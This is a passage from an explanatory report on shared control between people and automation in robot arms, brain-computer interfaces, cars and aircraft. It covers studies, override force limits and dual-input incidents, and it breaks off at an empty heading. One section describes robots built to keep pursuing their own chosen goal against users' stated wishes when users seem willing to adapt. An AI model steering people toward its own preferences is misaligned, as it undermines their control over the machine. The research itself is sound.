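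A 54-year-old woman had received her implants 31 months earlier. She could once control up to ten separate movements of the arm, but as the signals deteriorated this fell to four: moving the hand in three directions, plus opening and closing it. A 28-year-old man had received his implants only weeks before, in areas that process touch and spatial information rather than in the motor area. Both had two minutes to pick up a cube and put it on a box, a task from a standard test of arm function after a stroke.

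The woman succeeded in 78% of trials with blending and 22% without it. The man succeeded in 46% with blending and none without it. On a scale from 1 to 10, the woman's average difficulty rating fell from 7.7 to 4.1 and the man's from 8.1 to 4.4. The participants did not know in advance which method they would get, though they could tell when the assistance was active.

The system combined velocities only when the robot's hand was inside an imaginary cone extending 25 centimetres from a good grasping position. The AI weight α was about 0.01 at the far end of the cone, 0.5 at 15 centimetres and 0.999 at the grasping position. α was between 0.25 and 0.75 for less than 5 centimetres of the approach, so in effect the AI smoothly took over control of the hand's position. The person still decided when to close the hand, and got back full control of its movement after a successful grasp.

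Measurements of the woman's successful trials suggest that assistance helped mainly near the cube. With assistance, the robot's hand typically travelled 0.70 metres before her first attempt to grasp the cube, compared with 2.04 metres without assistance. The distances travelled while carrying the cube were similar, at 1.34 metres with assistance and 1.51 without. The hand also moved more slowly near the table with assistance, which made it less likely to knock the cube away.

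Besides averaging near the cube, the computer kept the hand open during the approach and ignored commands that would have closed it too early. After the grasp, the computer ignored brief commands to open the hand, which could have caused it to drop the cube. These measures probably produced part of the improvement, but Downey and colleagues did not test them separately.

A second task tested whether the AI would pull the hand to the wrong object. The man had to lift one of two cubes 10 centimetres apart, and the computer was not told which. He succeeded in 22 of 24 trials with blending and 11 of 24 without it. Blending also cut his median time for a successful trial from 26.3 seconds to 8.3. He lifted the wrong cube only once with blending. The cone probably helped, because the AI did not intervene until the hand was approaching a particular cube, and the man could regain control by moving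 the hand out of the cone.

In the one session that the 2015 paper covers, the woman succeeded on 11 of 12 cubes with blending and none without it. Over three sessions, her success rates were 78% with blending and 22% without it, so the benefit was smaller than the 2015 paper suggested.

In another test from the 2015 paper, she moved a block back and forth as often as possible in two minutes. In the first session, she averaged 5.0 transfers with blending and 4.0 without it, and the researchers called the result inconclusive. The arm had sometimes hidden the block from the camera. In the second session, she waited for the camera to find the block before moving, and averaged 5.5 transfers with blending and 0.5 without it. Her average with blending had barely improved. The gap widened mainly because her unassisted control was much worse that day, as can happen when brain signals are unstable.

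The study had only two participants, but it shows that blending can make a previously impossible task possible. Each participant did dozens of trials, and for both the difference in success was far too large to be due to chance. We can infer little from two people about how many others would benefit, or by how much. The study also did not include a simple takeover, so we cannot tell from it whether a gradual blend was better than letting the computer complete the approach.

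### Brain signals without surgery

A cap of electrodes on the scalp avoids surgery but gives a less reliable signal than an implant. UCLA Samueli's *AI Co-Pilot Boosts Noninvasive Brain-Computer Interface by Interpreting User Intent* (2025) describes a system from Jonathan Kao's laboratory at the University of California, Los Angeles, that uses AI to compensate. Software translates the brain signals into movements of a cursor or robot arm. A second AI system watches these movements through a camera, infers what the person wants and helps them do it.

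According to a comment published by Science Media Centre Spain, blending can work because people mostly use these interfaces to reach a goal, such as a glass of water or an icon on a screen. Once the goal is known, the remaining movements are fairly predictable and an AI can help with them, so the hard part is identifying the goal.

Four people tested the system, three without motor impairments and one paralysed from the waist down. In one task, they moved a cursor to eight targets and held it on each for at least half a second. According to the review *Non-Invasive Brain-Computer Interfaces*, the unimpaired participants reached targets at 2.1 times their unassisted rate with the AI's help, and the paralysed participant at 3.9 times his. In the other task, they used a robot arm to move four blocks to new positions. The paralysed participant could not complete this task without the AI. With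 it, he had a success rate of 93% and took about six and a half minutes.

These gains are large, but they are not evidence for averaging in particular, because neither the university's account nor the review specifies how the system combines the person's command with the AI's. It may use a weighted average, but an AI can also help by adjusting a movement toward a likely target or by completing an action itself. The participants also differed from the people who most need such a system, because someone paralysed from the waist down can usually still use their hands.

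In a newer approach, the person no longer controls the arm continuously. *NI-ACT* (Li, Lee and colleagues, 2026) used a brief brain signal to select which object a robot should grasp, and a trained model then moved the arm using cameras. The researchers tested it with recordings from monkeys and a simulated arm, so nobody controlled the robot live. The arm completed the grasp in 81% of 132 new scenes. When the researchers replaced the brain signal but kept the scene the same, the arm's target changed to match, which shows that the signal determined the goal.

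With this method, noise in the brain signal no longer disturbs every movement, and no commands are averaged. But if the system identifies the wrong goal, it moves toward the wrong object for the whole attempt. In the implant trial, the arm still responded to the man's commands during the approach, so he could steer it away from a cube that the computer had wrongly chosen. Being able to correct such errors is a reason to keep some continuous human input, even when it is very noisy.

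### Who benefits most

Across these studies, assistance usually improved performance most when the person's own control was poor. With a sip-puff switch, it prevented about 20 collisions or more per drive, but it did not significantly help able-bodied people driving with a joystick. It allowed a man with a brain implant to do a task he could not do without it, but it did not raise the success rate of experts who could already do nearly every task.

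The pattern fits the variance formula, but part of it has a simpler explanation. Someone who already succeeds in 99% of trials has almost no room to improve, however good the assistance is. People with severe disabilities can also have good control. The man with quadriplegia in Zhou and colleagues' study was a skilled operator who gained some speed from assistance but still preferred to steer without it.

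Testing in a simulator instead of a real wheelchair can also change the result. People could drive less carefully in a simulator because a crash can't hurt them and they don't feel the chair turn or brake. This would inflate the number of collisions that assistance can prevent. People may also resist an unexpected movement more strongly when they are sitting in the machine that makes it.

Designers still lack the evidence that would help them most, a comparison of blending with takeover among people who rely on these machines and have had enough practice to learn both. In Zhou and colleagues' case study, one man with no practice in either found takeover less work than equal blending, both in simulation and on the real arm.

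## What happens when two parties steer the same car or aircraft?

A driver and a computer can share a car's steering in two ways. In haptic shared control, both turn the same steering wheel, so the driver feels what the computer is doing. With steer-by-wire, no shaft joins the steering wheel to the front wheels. Software sets the angle of the front wheels and can average the driver's command with the computer's. Both designs are forms of blending. *Shared Control for Vehicle Lane-Changing with Uncertain Driver Behaviors* (2025) describes blending as more flexible than switching control back and forth, and as the dominant approach to shared control.

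### Two torques on one wheel

Griffiths and Gillespie, in *Sharing Control Between Human and Automation Using Haptic Interface*, gave an early description of the haptic design, in which a motor moves the control and the person can go along with it or override it. *Consideration of communication in human–machine interaction for cooperative trajectory planning* describes the control loop for a car, in which the driver and the computer each apply a torque, or turning force, and the tyres push back through the steering. The driver feels the result, and the computer measures the wheel's angle.

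total torque = driver's torque + computer's torque + tyres' torque

If the driver applies 4 newton metres (Nm) to the right and the computer applies 3 Nm to the left, only 1 Nm remains to turn the wheel against the tyres. If both apply 3 Nm in opposite directions, they cancel, and the tyres pull the wheel back toward the centre.

This sum can still produce a weighted average. Suppose that the driver and the computer each act like a spring, pulling harder the further the wheel is from their target angle. The driver's target is h and the computer's is m, and their stiffnesses are k and c. Ignoring the tyres, the wheel settles at the angle θ where the two pulls balance:

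k · (h − θ) = c · (θ − m)

θ = (1 − α) · h + α · m, with α = c/(k + c)

The AI weight α therefore depends on how stiffly each party holds the wheel, and the driver can lower it by tensing their arms. Suppose the driver wants the wheel at 30 degrees to start overtaking, while the computer wants it at 0 to stay in lane. If both have a stiffness of 0.2 Nm per degree, the wheel settles at 15 degrees, with each pulling at 3 Nm. A driver who triples their stiffness gets the wheel to 22.5 degrees, but now each pulls at 4.5 Nm. If the computer also responds by pulling harder, the wheel's position comes to depend on which of them can pull harder.

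A cap on the motor's torque limits this contest. With a cap of 3 Nm, the stiffer driver gets the wheel to 25 degrees, and a driver who applies a steady 3 Nm can hold it at 30. *Cyber Racing Coach* (2025) describes a system that teaches people to drive a race car. At the system's highest level of assistance, by contrast, the motor cancels the driver's torque with an equal and opposite one, leaving only the computer's torque. At the end of the training, the driver has full control.

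A driver and a computer sharing a steering wheel can still make incompatible choices, as in the wheelchair example, but the driver can at least feel the computer pulling the other way.

### Averaging by wire

With steer-by-wire, the driver may not feel this opposition unless engineers program a motor to reproduce it, but the car responds less than usual to the steering wheel. Suppose the front wheels must turn 5 degrees to avoid an obstacle, while the computer commands 0. The driver must then command 5/(1 − α) degrees, which is 10 when α is 0.5 and 25 when α is 0.8.

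*Indirect Shared Control of Highly Automated Vehicles for Cooperative Driving* (2017) studied this kind of weighted sum with a mathematical model of a driver. When the driver and the computer were following the same path, a higher α reduced the driver's effort and kept the car closer to the path. But a higher α increased the driver's effort when the driver had to avoid an obstacle that the computer was not avoiding.

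The proposed remedy was to monitor the driver's intention and switch the weights automatically when that intention conflicted with the computer's. After a switch, the modelled driver's input dropped suddenly, as one would expect from a driver who had been oversteering to compensate. The modelled driver can adjust immediately, but a person needs time to notice the change. In the example, a driver commanding 25 degrees at an α of 0.8 turns the front wheels by 5 degrees. If α drops to 0.2 and the driver doesn't react at once, the same command turns the wheels by 20 degrees.

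### When the computer steers well

Tests with people also show benefits when the computer is steering toward the right place. *Buzz Buzz* (2026) summarises several earlier studies of haptic shared control. In Mulder and Abbink's 2011 study, the hit rate with 1.4 seconds to contact was 15.2% with haptic shared control and 21.2% with manual steering. Mulder and colleagues found in 2012 that drivers improved their safety performance with less steering activity. When Tsoi and colleagues studied lane changes in 2010, haptic shared control increased the torque at the start of the change, but drivers then kept to their lane better than without it. The extra torque may have come from guidance still holding the car in its old lane.

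Weakening the computer's guidance when the driver grips harder may help further. *Adaptive driver-automation shared steering control via forearm surface electromyography measurement* (2020) describes a simulator test in which forearm sensors estimated the grip of ten drivers during a double lane change. Guidance that weakened as grip strength rose reduced workload and the risk of leaving the lane, compared with both manual driving and constant-strength guidance. In the spring example, this rule lowers α both because the driver becomes stiffer and because the computer becomes less stiff. However, the researchers did not observe drivers and the system adapting to each other over time, and most of the drivers were men.

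Marcano, Sarabia and colleagues (2024), in *Validation of critical maneuvers based on shared control*, used a moving simulator to test eight drivers in two harder situations, overtaking with poor visibility and swerving to avoid a collision. Shared control improved safety and drivers' acceptance compared with driving without it. Like most of the robot-arm and wheelchair trials, the study did not compare blending with another form of help.

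### When the computer steers toward a collision

*Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control* (George, Suryana and colleagues, 2026) compared haptic shared control with takeover when the computer made a dangerous mistake. Twenty-four people aged 23 to 36 wore virtual-reality headsets and repeatedly overtook slower traffic on a two-lane road with oncoming vehicles. Cruise control held the speed at 50 kilometres per hour, so participants could only steer. The computer followed a path recorded in advance. Once in every assisted run, this path led toward a motorcycle, and the computer gave no warning.

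Each person drove four runs with each method. In the takeover version, the computer gave up control when the driver applied more than 0.2 Nm, and its torque returned gradually after the driver stayed below that level for a second. George and colleagues measured conflict by multiplying the two torques whenever they opposed each other. For example, 3 Nm from the driver against 2 Nm from the computer gives a score of 6. They reported the differences in standard deviations, a measure of how much results usually vary.

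| Measure | Takeover compared with haptic shared control | Statistically significant? |
|---|---|---|
| Driver's reaction time | 1.33 longer | Yes |
| Driver's highest torque | 0.57 higher | Yes |
| Shortest time to collision | 0.35 shorter | Yes |
| Average torque conflict | 0.10 lower | No |
| Jerkiness of the car's path | 0.10 lower | No |
| Deviation from the computer's path | 0.10 lower | No |

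Drivers responded sooner, needed less peak force and stayed farther from the motorcycle with haptic shared control than with takeover. This was probably because they were already correcting the computer continuously and could feel the wheel begin to turn the wrong way. With takeover, a driver who had relaxed their hold on the wheel had to see the danger before responding.

The difference in reaction time is hard to interpret because the researchers detected the driver's response differently in the two versions. With haptic shared control, they counted the first moment the torques opposed each other, which could include the driver's arms passively resisting the wheel before the driver had decided to act. The time to collision, which does not depend on this definition, was also better with haptic shared control, though by a smaller margin.

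Takeover did not significantly reduce torque conflict. The computer was supposed to give way, but its torque kept returning after each intervention and could then oppose the driver again. When conflict was higher, drivers agreed less that the car understood their intentions. Neither version of the car adapted to the driver's intentions, so these ratings depended on how well its fixed path and steering forces happened to suit the driver.

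George and colleagues tested simple versions of both methods. Audible warnings and requests to take control might have shortened reaction times, but their takeover system lacked them. The participants came from a university community and knew that the automation could fail, and the researchers call the results preliminary. Still, the experiment is some evidence against the argument that a person can correct an AI's mistake only if the AI gives up control completely.

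### How hard the computer may push

A weak steering motor may be unable to prevent a crash, while a strong one may prevent the driver from correcting the computer. In *Lateral Evasive Maneuver with Shared Control Algorithm*, Sarabia, Marcano and colleagues (2024) designed an experiment around this trade-off. Twenty-four people drove a simulated car at 90 kilometres per hour. Sometimes a motorcycle hidden behind an oncoming car pulled out into their lane. When the software predicted that the motorcycle and the driver's car would come too close within the next 1.5 seconds, it moved the car's target path to the right edge of the lane, and the motor turned the wheel toward that path.

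The motor could apply up to 3, 6 or 12 Nm. Participants tried each level once while watching the road and once while solving picture puzzles on a touchscreen, with one hand on the wheel. They also drove without assistance. Sarabia and colleagues had chosen the three levels through repeated testing:

- 3 Nm helped the driver react faster, but the driver could easily override it.
- 6 Nm was the minimum needed to avoid the crash safely, and the driver could still override it.
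- 12 Nm overpowered the driver.

Even 12 Nm could not guarantee that the car would avoid the motorcycle, because there was so little time. Sarabia and colleagues report that earlier lane-keeping systems used 2 to 4 Nm, while studies of more dangerous situations used 5, 8 or nearly 10 Nm.

*UN Regulation No 171* (2024), from the United Nations Economic Commission for Europe (UNECE), limits this force for systems that continuously assist with both steering and speed while the driver remains responsible. Any steering input from the driver must override the system's steering, and the effort needed to do so must not exceed 50 newtons, about the weight of 5 kilograms. The system may stay active during the override, provided the driver's input has priority. It may also allow small corrections, for instance to avoid a pothole.

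The rule limits force at the rim of the wheel, whereas researchers usually report torque. On a steering wheel with a radius of 19 centimetres, 50 newtons corresponds to 50 × 0.19 = 9.5 Nm. Sarabia and colleagues' levels of 3, 6 and 12 Nm would correspond to about 16, 32 and 63 newtons. The strongest setting would exceed the limit, but the one they considered just sufficient would not. The 0.2 Nm that triggered a takeover in George and colleagues' experiment corresponds to about 1 newton.

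An amendment to the older UN Regulation 79, also from UNECE, sets the same 50-newton limit for emergency steering functions, so even in an emergency the system should not overpower the driver. The 2008 text of Regulation 79 on EUR-Lex, the European Union's legal database, predates that limit but already described the driver as able to override steering assistance at any time by deliberate action.

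A force limit is not enough if the driver reacts too late. Regulation 171 therefore also requires that drivers, given the time they need to react, be able to control the effects of the system's actions, including its failures. Manufacturers can meet this requirement partly by limiting the system's steering output.

Under Regulation 171, if the driver brakes harder than the system, the driver's braking overrides the system's instead of being averaged with it. This prevents the failure in the earlier wheelchair example, where a computer that did not brake halved the user's braking. Similarly, if the driver presses the accelerator to demand more acceleration than the system does, the driver overrides the system's speed control.

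### Choosing between plans

Limiting the motor's force makes it easier for the driver to override the computer, but the driver may be wrong. The driver and the computer may also plan different manoeuvres that each have some merit. *SAFe-Copilot* (Nguyen, Aasi and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that compares the two plans before the car acts, then chooses one or combines parts of both into a new plan.

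The system first converts the computer's planned path and the driver's inputs from numbers into words. It labels the path as stopping, turning, slowing down or driving forward, according to its length and direction. It labels the driver's braking as light, moderate, strong or maximum, and their steering as left, right or neutral. A vision-language model, which works with images and text, receives these descriptions and three recent camera images. The model infers what the driver is trying to do and decides on a plan. Nguyen and colleagues used an April 2025 version of OpenAI's o3.

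In one example, a driver steers left around an open car door while traffic approaches in the other lane. Nguyen and colleagues argue that averaging the driver's path with the computer's would produce a path that matched neither plan. Their system instead combined elements of both, allowing the car to cross the solid yellow line temporarily, provided it returned to its lane when safe.

This approach loses fine control. Any steering angle above about 3 degrees counts as left or right, so a gentle correction and a sharp swerve can get the same label. If the system selects the driver's plan, software carries out a standard manoeuvre, such as a lane change, instead of following the driver's exact steering. Reasoning models can also take seconds to answer, and a car at 50 kilometres per hour covers about 14 metres each second. The method is therefore better suited to choosing a manoeuvre than to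 a last-moment swerve.

Nguyen and colleagues tested these choices with simulated human input. They designed 40 driving scenarios, specified the human's plan in each, and varied how often the plan was correct. A plan counted as correct if it avoided a collision and let the car finish its route.

| How often the simulated human was right | Accuracy when always following the human | SAFe-Copilot's accuracy | Share of the human plans it accepted that were correct |
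|---|---|---|---|
| 75% | 75% | 100% | 100% |
| 50% | 50% | 93.3% | 88.2% |
| 25% | 25% | 90.0% | 80.0% |

SAFe-Copilot accepted every correct human plan at all three levels. Its errors came from accepting wrong plans, which made up a larger share of the accepted plans as the human became less reliable. The figures in the last row are not quite consistent. If the system accepted every correct plan, an accuracy of 90% and a precision of 80% imply that the human was right 40% of the time, not 25%. Fixed rules written by a language model did much worse, with accuracy of 59% to 62%, partly because they rejected safe manoeuvres that crossed a solid line.

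In an online survey, 38 people looked at still images and descriptions of the same 40 scenarios. They agreed with the system's choice in 92% of cases and found it unacceptable in 5.3%. They made these judgments at leisure, so the results do not show how a driver would feel when the car rejected their steering in traffic.

A further simulation covered 180 scenarios, and the system asked for human input when the computer's proposed paths varied widely or kept changing. The collision rate fell from 46.1% for the computer alone to 38.9%, and the route completion rate rose from 65.5% to 74.2%. Nguyen and colleagues left more extensive tests with live drivers for future work. They did not compare the system with a weighted average, so the results support choosing between plans but do not show how much worse averaging would have been.

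### Two pilots on the controls

Aviation incidents offer evidence about what happens when two pilots control one aircraft at the same time. These incidents cannot show how a person and an AI would behave, but the aircraft still has to combine two parties' inputs.

On modern Airbus aircraft, each pilot has a separate sidestick. The flight computers add the two inputs and limit the sum to the full movement of one stick, according to *Lateral Console*, documentation from FlyByWire, a project that simulates Airbus aircraft. If both pilots pull halfway back, the aircraft receives a full pull, twice what either pilot commanded. If one pulls fully back and the other pushes halfway forward, it receives half a pull, and if their inputs are equal and opposite, they cancel.

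Only one pilot should be using a stick at any time, so this sum is not a normal way to fly. When both do, two green lights come on and a recorded voice announces "DUAL INPUT". Either pilot can then press a button on the stick to take priority. On the Airbus A330, according to a post on a pilots' forum (Dave Clarke Fife, 2015), the last pilot to press and hold the button has control, and the aircraft ignores the other stick. The aircraft adds the two inputs again when both pilots have released their buttons. If a stick jams, holding the button on the other one for 30 seconds locks the jammed stick out.

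A pilot's sidestick does not push back when the other pilot moves theirs, and it is hard to see what the other is doing. BEA's *Dual inputs*, an analysis by France's air accident investigator, attributes Airbus's addition of the warning to these problems. BEA also describes three cases in which pilots worked against each other in aircraft with conventional controls, which are mechanically linked so that each pilot can feel the other's force. People in aviation had long thought that simultaneous inputs were specific to aircraft with unlinked sidesticks.

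In May 2022, an Air France Boeing 777 was approaching Paris in cloud. The co-pilot, who was flying, was surprised by the aircraft's bank angle and broke off the landing. The nose rose quickly, surprising the captain, who pushed forward on the controls. Both pilots made inputs for 53 seconds. For 12 of those seconds, their opposing forces differed by more than the equivalent of 23 kilograms, the threshold at which the mechanism lets the two control columns move separately. The pilots then regained control and landed on another approach.

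The mechanism lets one pilot keep flying if the other's controls jam. While the columns are separate, the 777 sets its control surfaces by averaging the two column positions with equal weights, so equal and opposite inputs cancel here too.

A worse outcome followed in February 2014, when an ATR 72 operated by Virgin Australia Regional Airlines was descending toward Sydney. Windshear, a sudden change in the wind, increased the aircraft's airspeed, so the co-pilot reduced power and raised the nose to slow down. The captain, worried about exceeding the maximum speed, took hold of the controls without saying so. Unaware of this, the co-pilot pushed the other way, and the opposing forces disconnected the two sets of controls from each other.

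On an ATR, each pilot's control then moves only the elevator on its own side of the tail. Elevators raise or lower the nose. Moving them in opposite directions partly cancels this effect but still puts a load on the tail, which can be critical at high speed. The manoeuvre exceeded the aircraft's structural limit, seriously damaged the tail and injured a cabin crew member who was not wearing a seatbelt.

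In all three of BEA's cases, the captain was monitoring the co-pilot and reacted instinctively to what seemed an immediate danger. A driver who grabs the wheel from an automated system is in a similar position. Feeling the other pilot's force did not resolve these conflicts quickly, perhaps because a pilot can mistake it for turbulence or the aircraft's behaviour. This is a reason not to rely on force feedback alone in a car.

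Pilots are supposed to prevent such conflicts by announcing that they are taking control, but BEA calls this safeguard fragile under stress. In the 2022 ATR incident in French Polynesia, both pilots kept making inputs after the captain announced taking control. Australia's transport accident investigator, the ATSB, concluded after the 2014 accident that pilots would probably continue to make dual inputs, and that training did not address an aircraft design's potential vulnerability to them.

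After the Paris incident, Air France searched five years of flight data from its Boeing 777s and 787s and found no other case in which the linked controls had separated. But milder dual inputs were about as common with linked controls as with sidesticks. In 2022, the airline recorded 0.4 per 1,000 flights on its 777s, compared with 0.44 reported on its Airbus fleet. The main difference was that Airbus pilots were more likely to report dual inputs, because a warning had alerted them.

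## How do people react to blending, and who is responsible for the result?

People steer differently once a machine starts to help them, which creates a feedback loop in blended control. The AI infers the person's goal from their commands, and its assistance changes how the machine moves. The person adjusts their commands in response, and the AI treats the adjusted commands as new evidence about the goal. Most methods of intent prediction assume that people steer as they would without help.

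That assumption failed in an experiment reported in *Intentional User Adaptation to Shared Control Assistance* (Aronson and Short, 2024). Twenty-four people used arrow keys to move a very fast ball around a screen and pop bubbles. Each person played once with the AI weight α at 0, once at 0.5 and once at 1. When α was 1, the keys affected only the AI's estimate of which bubble the person wanted. People popped more bubbles with each increase in α, but they also played differently. Without help, 16 participants described specific techniques, such as lining up several bubbles. At α = 0.5, 11 said they aimed at clusters and left the fine movement to the AI. At α = 1, 10 said they pressed keys more or less at random, and the software still used those key presses to infer what they wanted. This did little harm in a game where every bubble was worth the same, but with a robot arm, a random command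 could select the wrong object.

### When a prediction confirms itself

Suppose a robot hand is 30 centimetres from each of two cups, the software slightly favours the left one, and the person lets go of the stick to think. Under the closeness rule, with help starting at 40 centimetres, the AI's weight α is 0.25, so the hand drifts toward the left cup at a quarter of the speed the AI commands. After 10 centimetres, α has doubled to 0.5, although the person has given no sign of wanting that cup. Software that infers the goal from the machine's past path has a similar weakness, because the AI has helped to shape that path.

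The person's resistance can also cause the software to misjudge their goal. If the AI pulls the hand left while the person wants a cup in the middle, the person has to steer right to stay on course. A predictor built on the assumption that people steer straight at their goal will treat this as evidence for a cup on the right, and the AI may then pull too far right.

Aronson and Short (2024), in *Control-Theoretic Analysis of Shared Control Systems*, worked out how hard it is to reverse a confident prediction. They analysed a widely used method in which the person's commands only update the probabilities of the goals, and the AI does all the moving. In logarithms, each update is an addition:

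score of a goal now = its previous score + how well the latest command fits it

This sum gives old commands as much weight as new ones, so the longer a person has steered toward one goal, the longer they need to redirect the AI to another. Suppose each command toward cup A multiplies the odds in its favour by 1.1, and the software updates 20 times a second. After two seconds the odds are 45 to 1. If the person then changes their mind and steers just as clearly toward cup B, they need another two seconds to bring the odds back to even. If they had steered toward cup A for ten seconds, they would need ten.

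Aronson and Short propose multiplying the previous score by a number k slightly below 1, so that old evidence gradually counts for less. With k = 0.95, the odds in the example level off at 6.7 to 1, and the person can bring them back to even in about 0.7 seconds, no matter how long they steered toward cup A. But the software's confidence never exceeds 87%, which limits α to 0.74 under the rule based on probability. Aronson and Short did not test the change with users.

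Changing goals is also a problem for learned controls. *Shared Autonomy with Learned Latent Actions* (2020) describes a robot that learns what each joystick movement should mean in each situation. In one test, simulated users headed for one coffee cup and later tried to switch to another. The longer they had pursued the wrong cup, the less able they were to leave it. Once the robot was confident of the goal, the joystick adjusted only how the hand approached that cup, and no movement could direct it to a different one. The researchers fixed this by training the robot to keep some joystick movements that could still change its estimate of the goal.

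People can sometimes work around misdirected help. In another experiment by Aronson and Short, 30 passers-by tried to pick up one of two cups of sweets with a robot arm while the AI pulled it toward three empty points around the cups. With α at 0.5, they succeeded in 35% of the first 120 attempts. Several found by trial and error that they could balance the arm above a cup, then lower it with only small corrections. According to the mathematical analysis, this was possible because at any point between the AI's goals, some set of goal probabilities makes the pulls toward those goals cancel.

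Sixteen participants who had succeeded at most once tried again with α at 0.2 and the arm at half speed, and they succeeded in 95% of attempts. The speed changed along with α, and nobody used the arm without the AI, so the experiment cannot show how much of the difficulty came from the blend.

### Robots that expect people to adapt

A person's willingness to change course can also be useful if the robot knows something they don't. *Human-Robot Mutual Adaptation in Shared Autonomy* (Nikolaidis, Hsu and colleagues, 2017) models each person as having an "adaptability" *a* between 0 and 1. (The paper writes it as α, but it is unrelated to the AI weight.) When the robot visibly heads for a different goal, the person switches to that goal with probability *a* and otherwise keeps their own.

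The robot does not know a, the probability that the person will give way, so it estimates a by disagreeing and watching the response. Suppose it starts with five equally likely values, 0, 0.25, 0.5, 0.75 and 1, which average 0.5. If the person clearly sees where the robot is going and keeps steering elsewhere, the robot multiplies the probability of each value by 1 − a, then rescales the probabilities to sum to 1. The average falls to 0.25 after one refusal and to 0.17 after two.

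Nikolaidis and colleagues then penalized the robot for disagreeing with the person. It earned 11 points for reaching the better goal and 10 for the worse one, but lost up to 0.32 points for each step on which it and the person pursued different goals. About three steps of open disagreement therefore cancel the gain from reaching the better goal. The robot keeps pursuing that goal if it expects the person to adapt, and switches to the person's goal if the person is stubborn.

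Researchers tested the new method in a study of 51 people, who used a joystick and a robot arm to clear two bottles off a table. Each person said which bottle they wanted first, and the researchers made the other one the better goal for the robot. Of the 16 people whose robot used the new method, 12 went along with the robot's choice in at least one of three trials, and nine did so in the last. Of the 17 whose robot followed their wishes, two changed bottles. A robot that always went for its own choice scored highest, but people trusted it less than the robot with the new method. Trust did not differ significantly between the new method and the robot that followed people's wishes, though the study could have missed a moderate difference because the groups were small.

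*Mathematical Models of Adaptation in Human-Robot Collaboration* (2017), a summary of this line of research, reports the same pattern when people and robots carried a table together and when they had to pass each other. Teams again performed better than with one-way adaptation, with similar levels of trust.

These results show that people will follow a robot, but not that they follow it only when it is right. The researchers chose which bottle to call better, and a robot that was mistaken about which was better would have led people to the worse one just as effectively. They had also told participants that the robot had "a mind of its own", which may have made resisting seem pointless or impolite.

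### The sense of control

Psychologists call the feeling of causing events through one's own actions the "sense of agency." *The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* reports the most direct test of it with a blended robot arm. In the study, 24 people guided a gripper to a small can at five values of α, without knowing which was in use, and then rated four statements such as "I felt as if I was controlling the movement of the robot arm." As α rose, ratings on all four statements fell and the arm's path became shorter, so people generally felt more in control when they performed worse. The correlation between sense of agency and path length was 0.52, and in some trials people gave a neutral or better rating even though the path was nearly direct.

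The loss of control is probably greater in ordinary use than in the experiment, where the AI always had the right target and changed only the direction of movement. The arm moved only while the person moved the stick, and the person chose its speed.

The researchers suggest monitoring the sense of agency through the angle between the person's command and the machine's movement. If the person pushes forward and the AI pushes left at the same speed, this angle is 18 degrees at α = 0.25, 45 degrees at 0.5 and 72 degrees at 0.75. Software could calculate the angle in every cycle and lower α when it got too large. Larger angles went with lower ratings, but the researchers had set α themselves, and a higher α both widens the angle and lowers the ratings. It is still unclear whether the angle provides any information about agency beyond what α already provides.

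When the same people could set α with a dial, α averaged near 0.5 in more than half of the trials, near 1 in about a fifth, and 0 in only 5%. The dial started at 0.5 and participants left it alone in two-thirds of trials, so the cluster near 0.5 may not reflect a preference for equal sharing. Most participants also could not reliably notice a difference of 0.1 in α, though they usually noticed a difference of 0.2.

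In *Human-in-the-Loop Optimization of Shared Autonomy in Assistive Robotics*, Gopinath, Jain and Argall (2016) had already given users this kind of choice. Their 17 participants, four of them with spinal cord injuries, asked an operator for "more" or "a little less" help controlling a robot arm until they were satisfied. The operator responded by changing how confident the AI had to be before helping, how quickly α rose with confidence, and α's maximum value.

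Everyone settled on a level of assistance, but often not the most efficient one. In 7 of 34 rounds, people were clearly slower at their chosen level than with maximum assistance, which they had already tried, and in 14 rounds they had to switch the joystick between modes more often. When they could adjust the level again before a second task, the uninjured participants reduced the assistance and performed worse, while those with spinal cord injuries increased it and performed better. Four people are too few to establish a general difference, and the man with quadriplegia in Zhou and colleagues' study preferred no assistance. But a designer who tuned α for uninjured volunteers could easily give the intended users too little help.

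*The Sense of Agency in Assistive Robotics Using Shared Autonomy* cites several experiments in which people's sense of agency grew stronger with more automation. Timing also seems to matter. *Agency-preserving robotic assistance for grasp slip recovery in body-powered prostheses* describes a study of artificial hands in which a motor tightened the grip when an object began to slip. This lowered users' sense of agency, but less so when the motor waited 400 or 500 milliseconds, about as long as the users themselves took to react. With that delay, a few users did not notice the help and apparently took the motor's movement for their own. Longer delays seemed to weaken users' sense of agency again.

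Who programs or operates a robot may affect people's sense of agency more than how autonomous the robot is. *Preserving Sense of Agency* (2025) surveyed 21 people, mostly young women at one American university, about household robots. Having a third party program or operate the robot lowered their expected sense of agency more than letting it act autonomously did. They also cared more about agency when a task seemed risky.

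The sense of agency is also hard to measure. Many psychologists measure it indirectly by asking people to estimate the delay between an action and its effect, which people tend to underestimate when they caused the effect. *Intentional binding reflects pair dynamics and sense of agency* reports that these estimates tracked the sense of agency when two people acted together but not when a person acted with a computer. Researchers studying blended control may therefore have to ask people about it directly.

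### Showing what the AI intends

Much of the conflict in blended control comes from people not knowing which goal the AI has inferred. *What Is My Robot Thinking?* tested whether telling them would help. The researchers had 25 people use a robot arm with blended control, and changed only the information they received, keeping the blending rule and intent prediction the same. In some trials, a tablet either outlined the object the AI predicted the person wanted or showed the AI's confidence that each object was the goal. In others, a voice gave one of these two kinds of information.

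All four displays significantly increased the share of time the AI predicted the right goal and reduced how often it changed its prediction. Since the prediction software was the same, people must have steered differently once they could see or hear its guess. The feedback loop now helped them, because they could correct a wrong guess early and stop correcting once it was right.

Showing extra detail did not measurably improve coordination. On a simple shelving task, 52% of participants preferred to see all the confidence levels, but on a cluttered sorting task, only 16% did and 48% preferred the single outline. Hardly anyone liked hearing the confidence levels read aloud. Trust rose less consistently than coordination. The single outline raised trust significantly on the sorting task, from 4.56 to 5.52 on a seven-point scale, but no display significantly raised it on the shelving task. Participants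 knew which display they were testing, which could have influenced their ratings more than their steering.

People can also get information from the machine's movement or the control itself, as when a driver feels the computer turn the steering wheel. Chen and colleagues compared their standard blended controller with one that used a "guidance field" to convey the robot's intended direction, and report smoother coordination and closer agreement between person and robot with the guidance field. The guidance field also changed the assistance, so the improvement may not come from the information alone. Of the 12 participants, seven preferred a control that let them feel forces and five preferred an ordinary joystick.

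### What happens when people rely on the help

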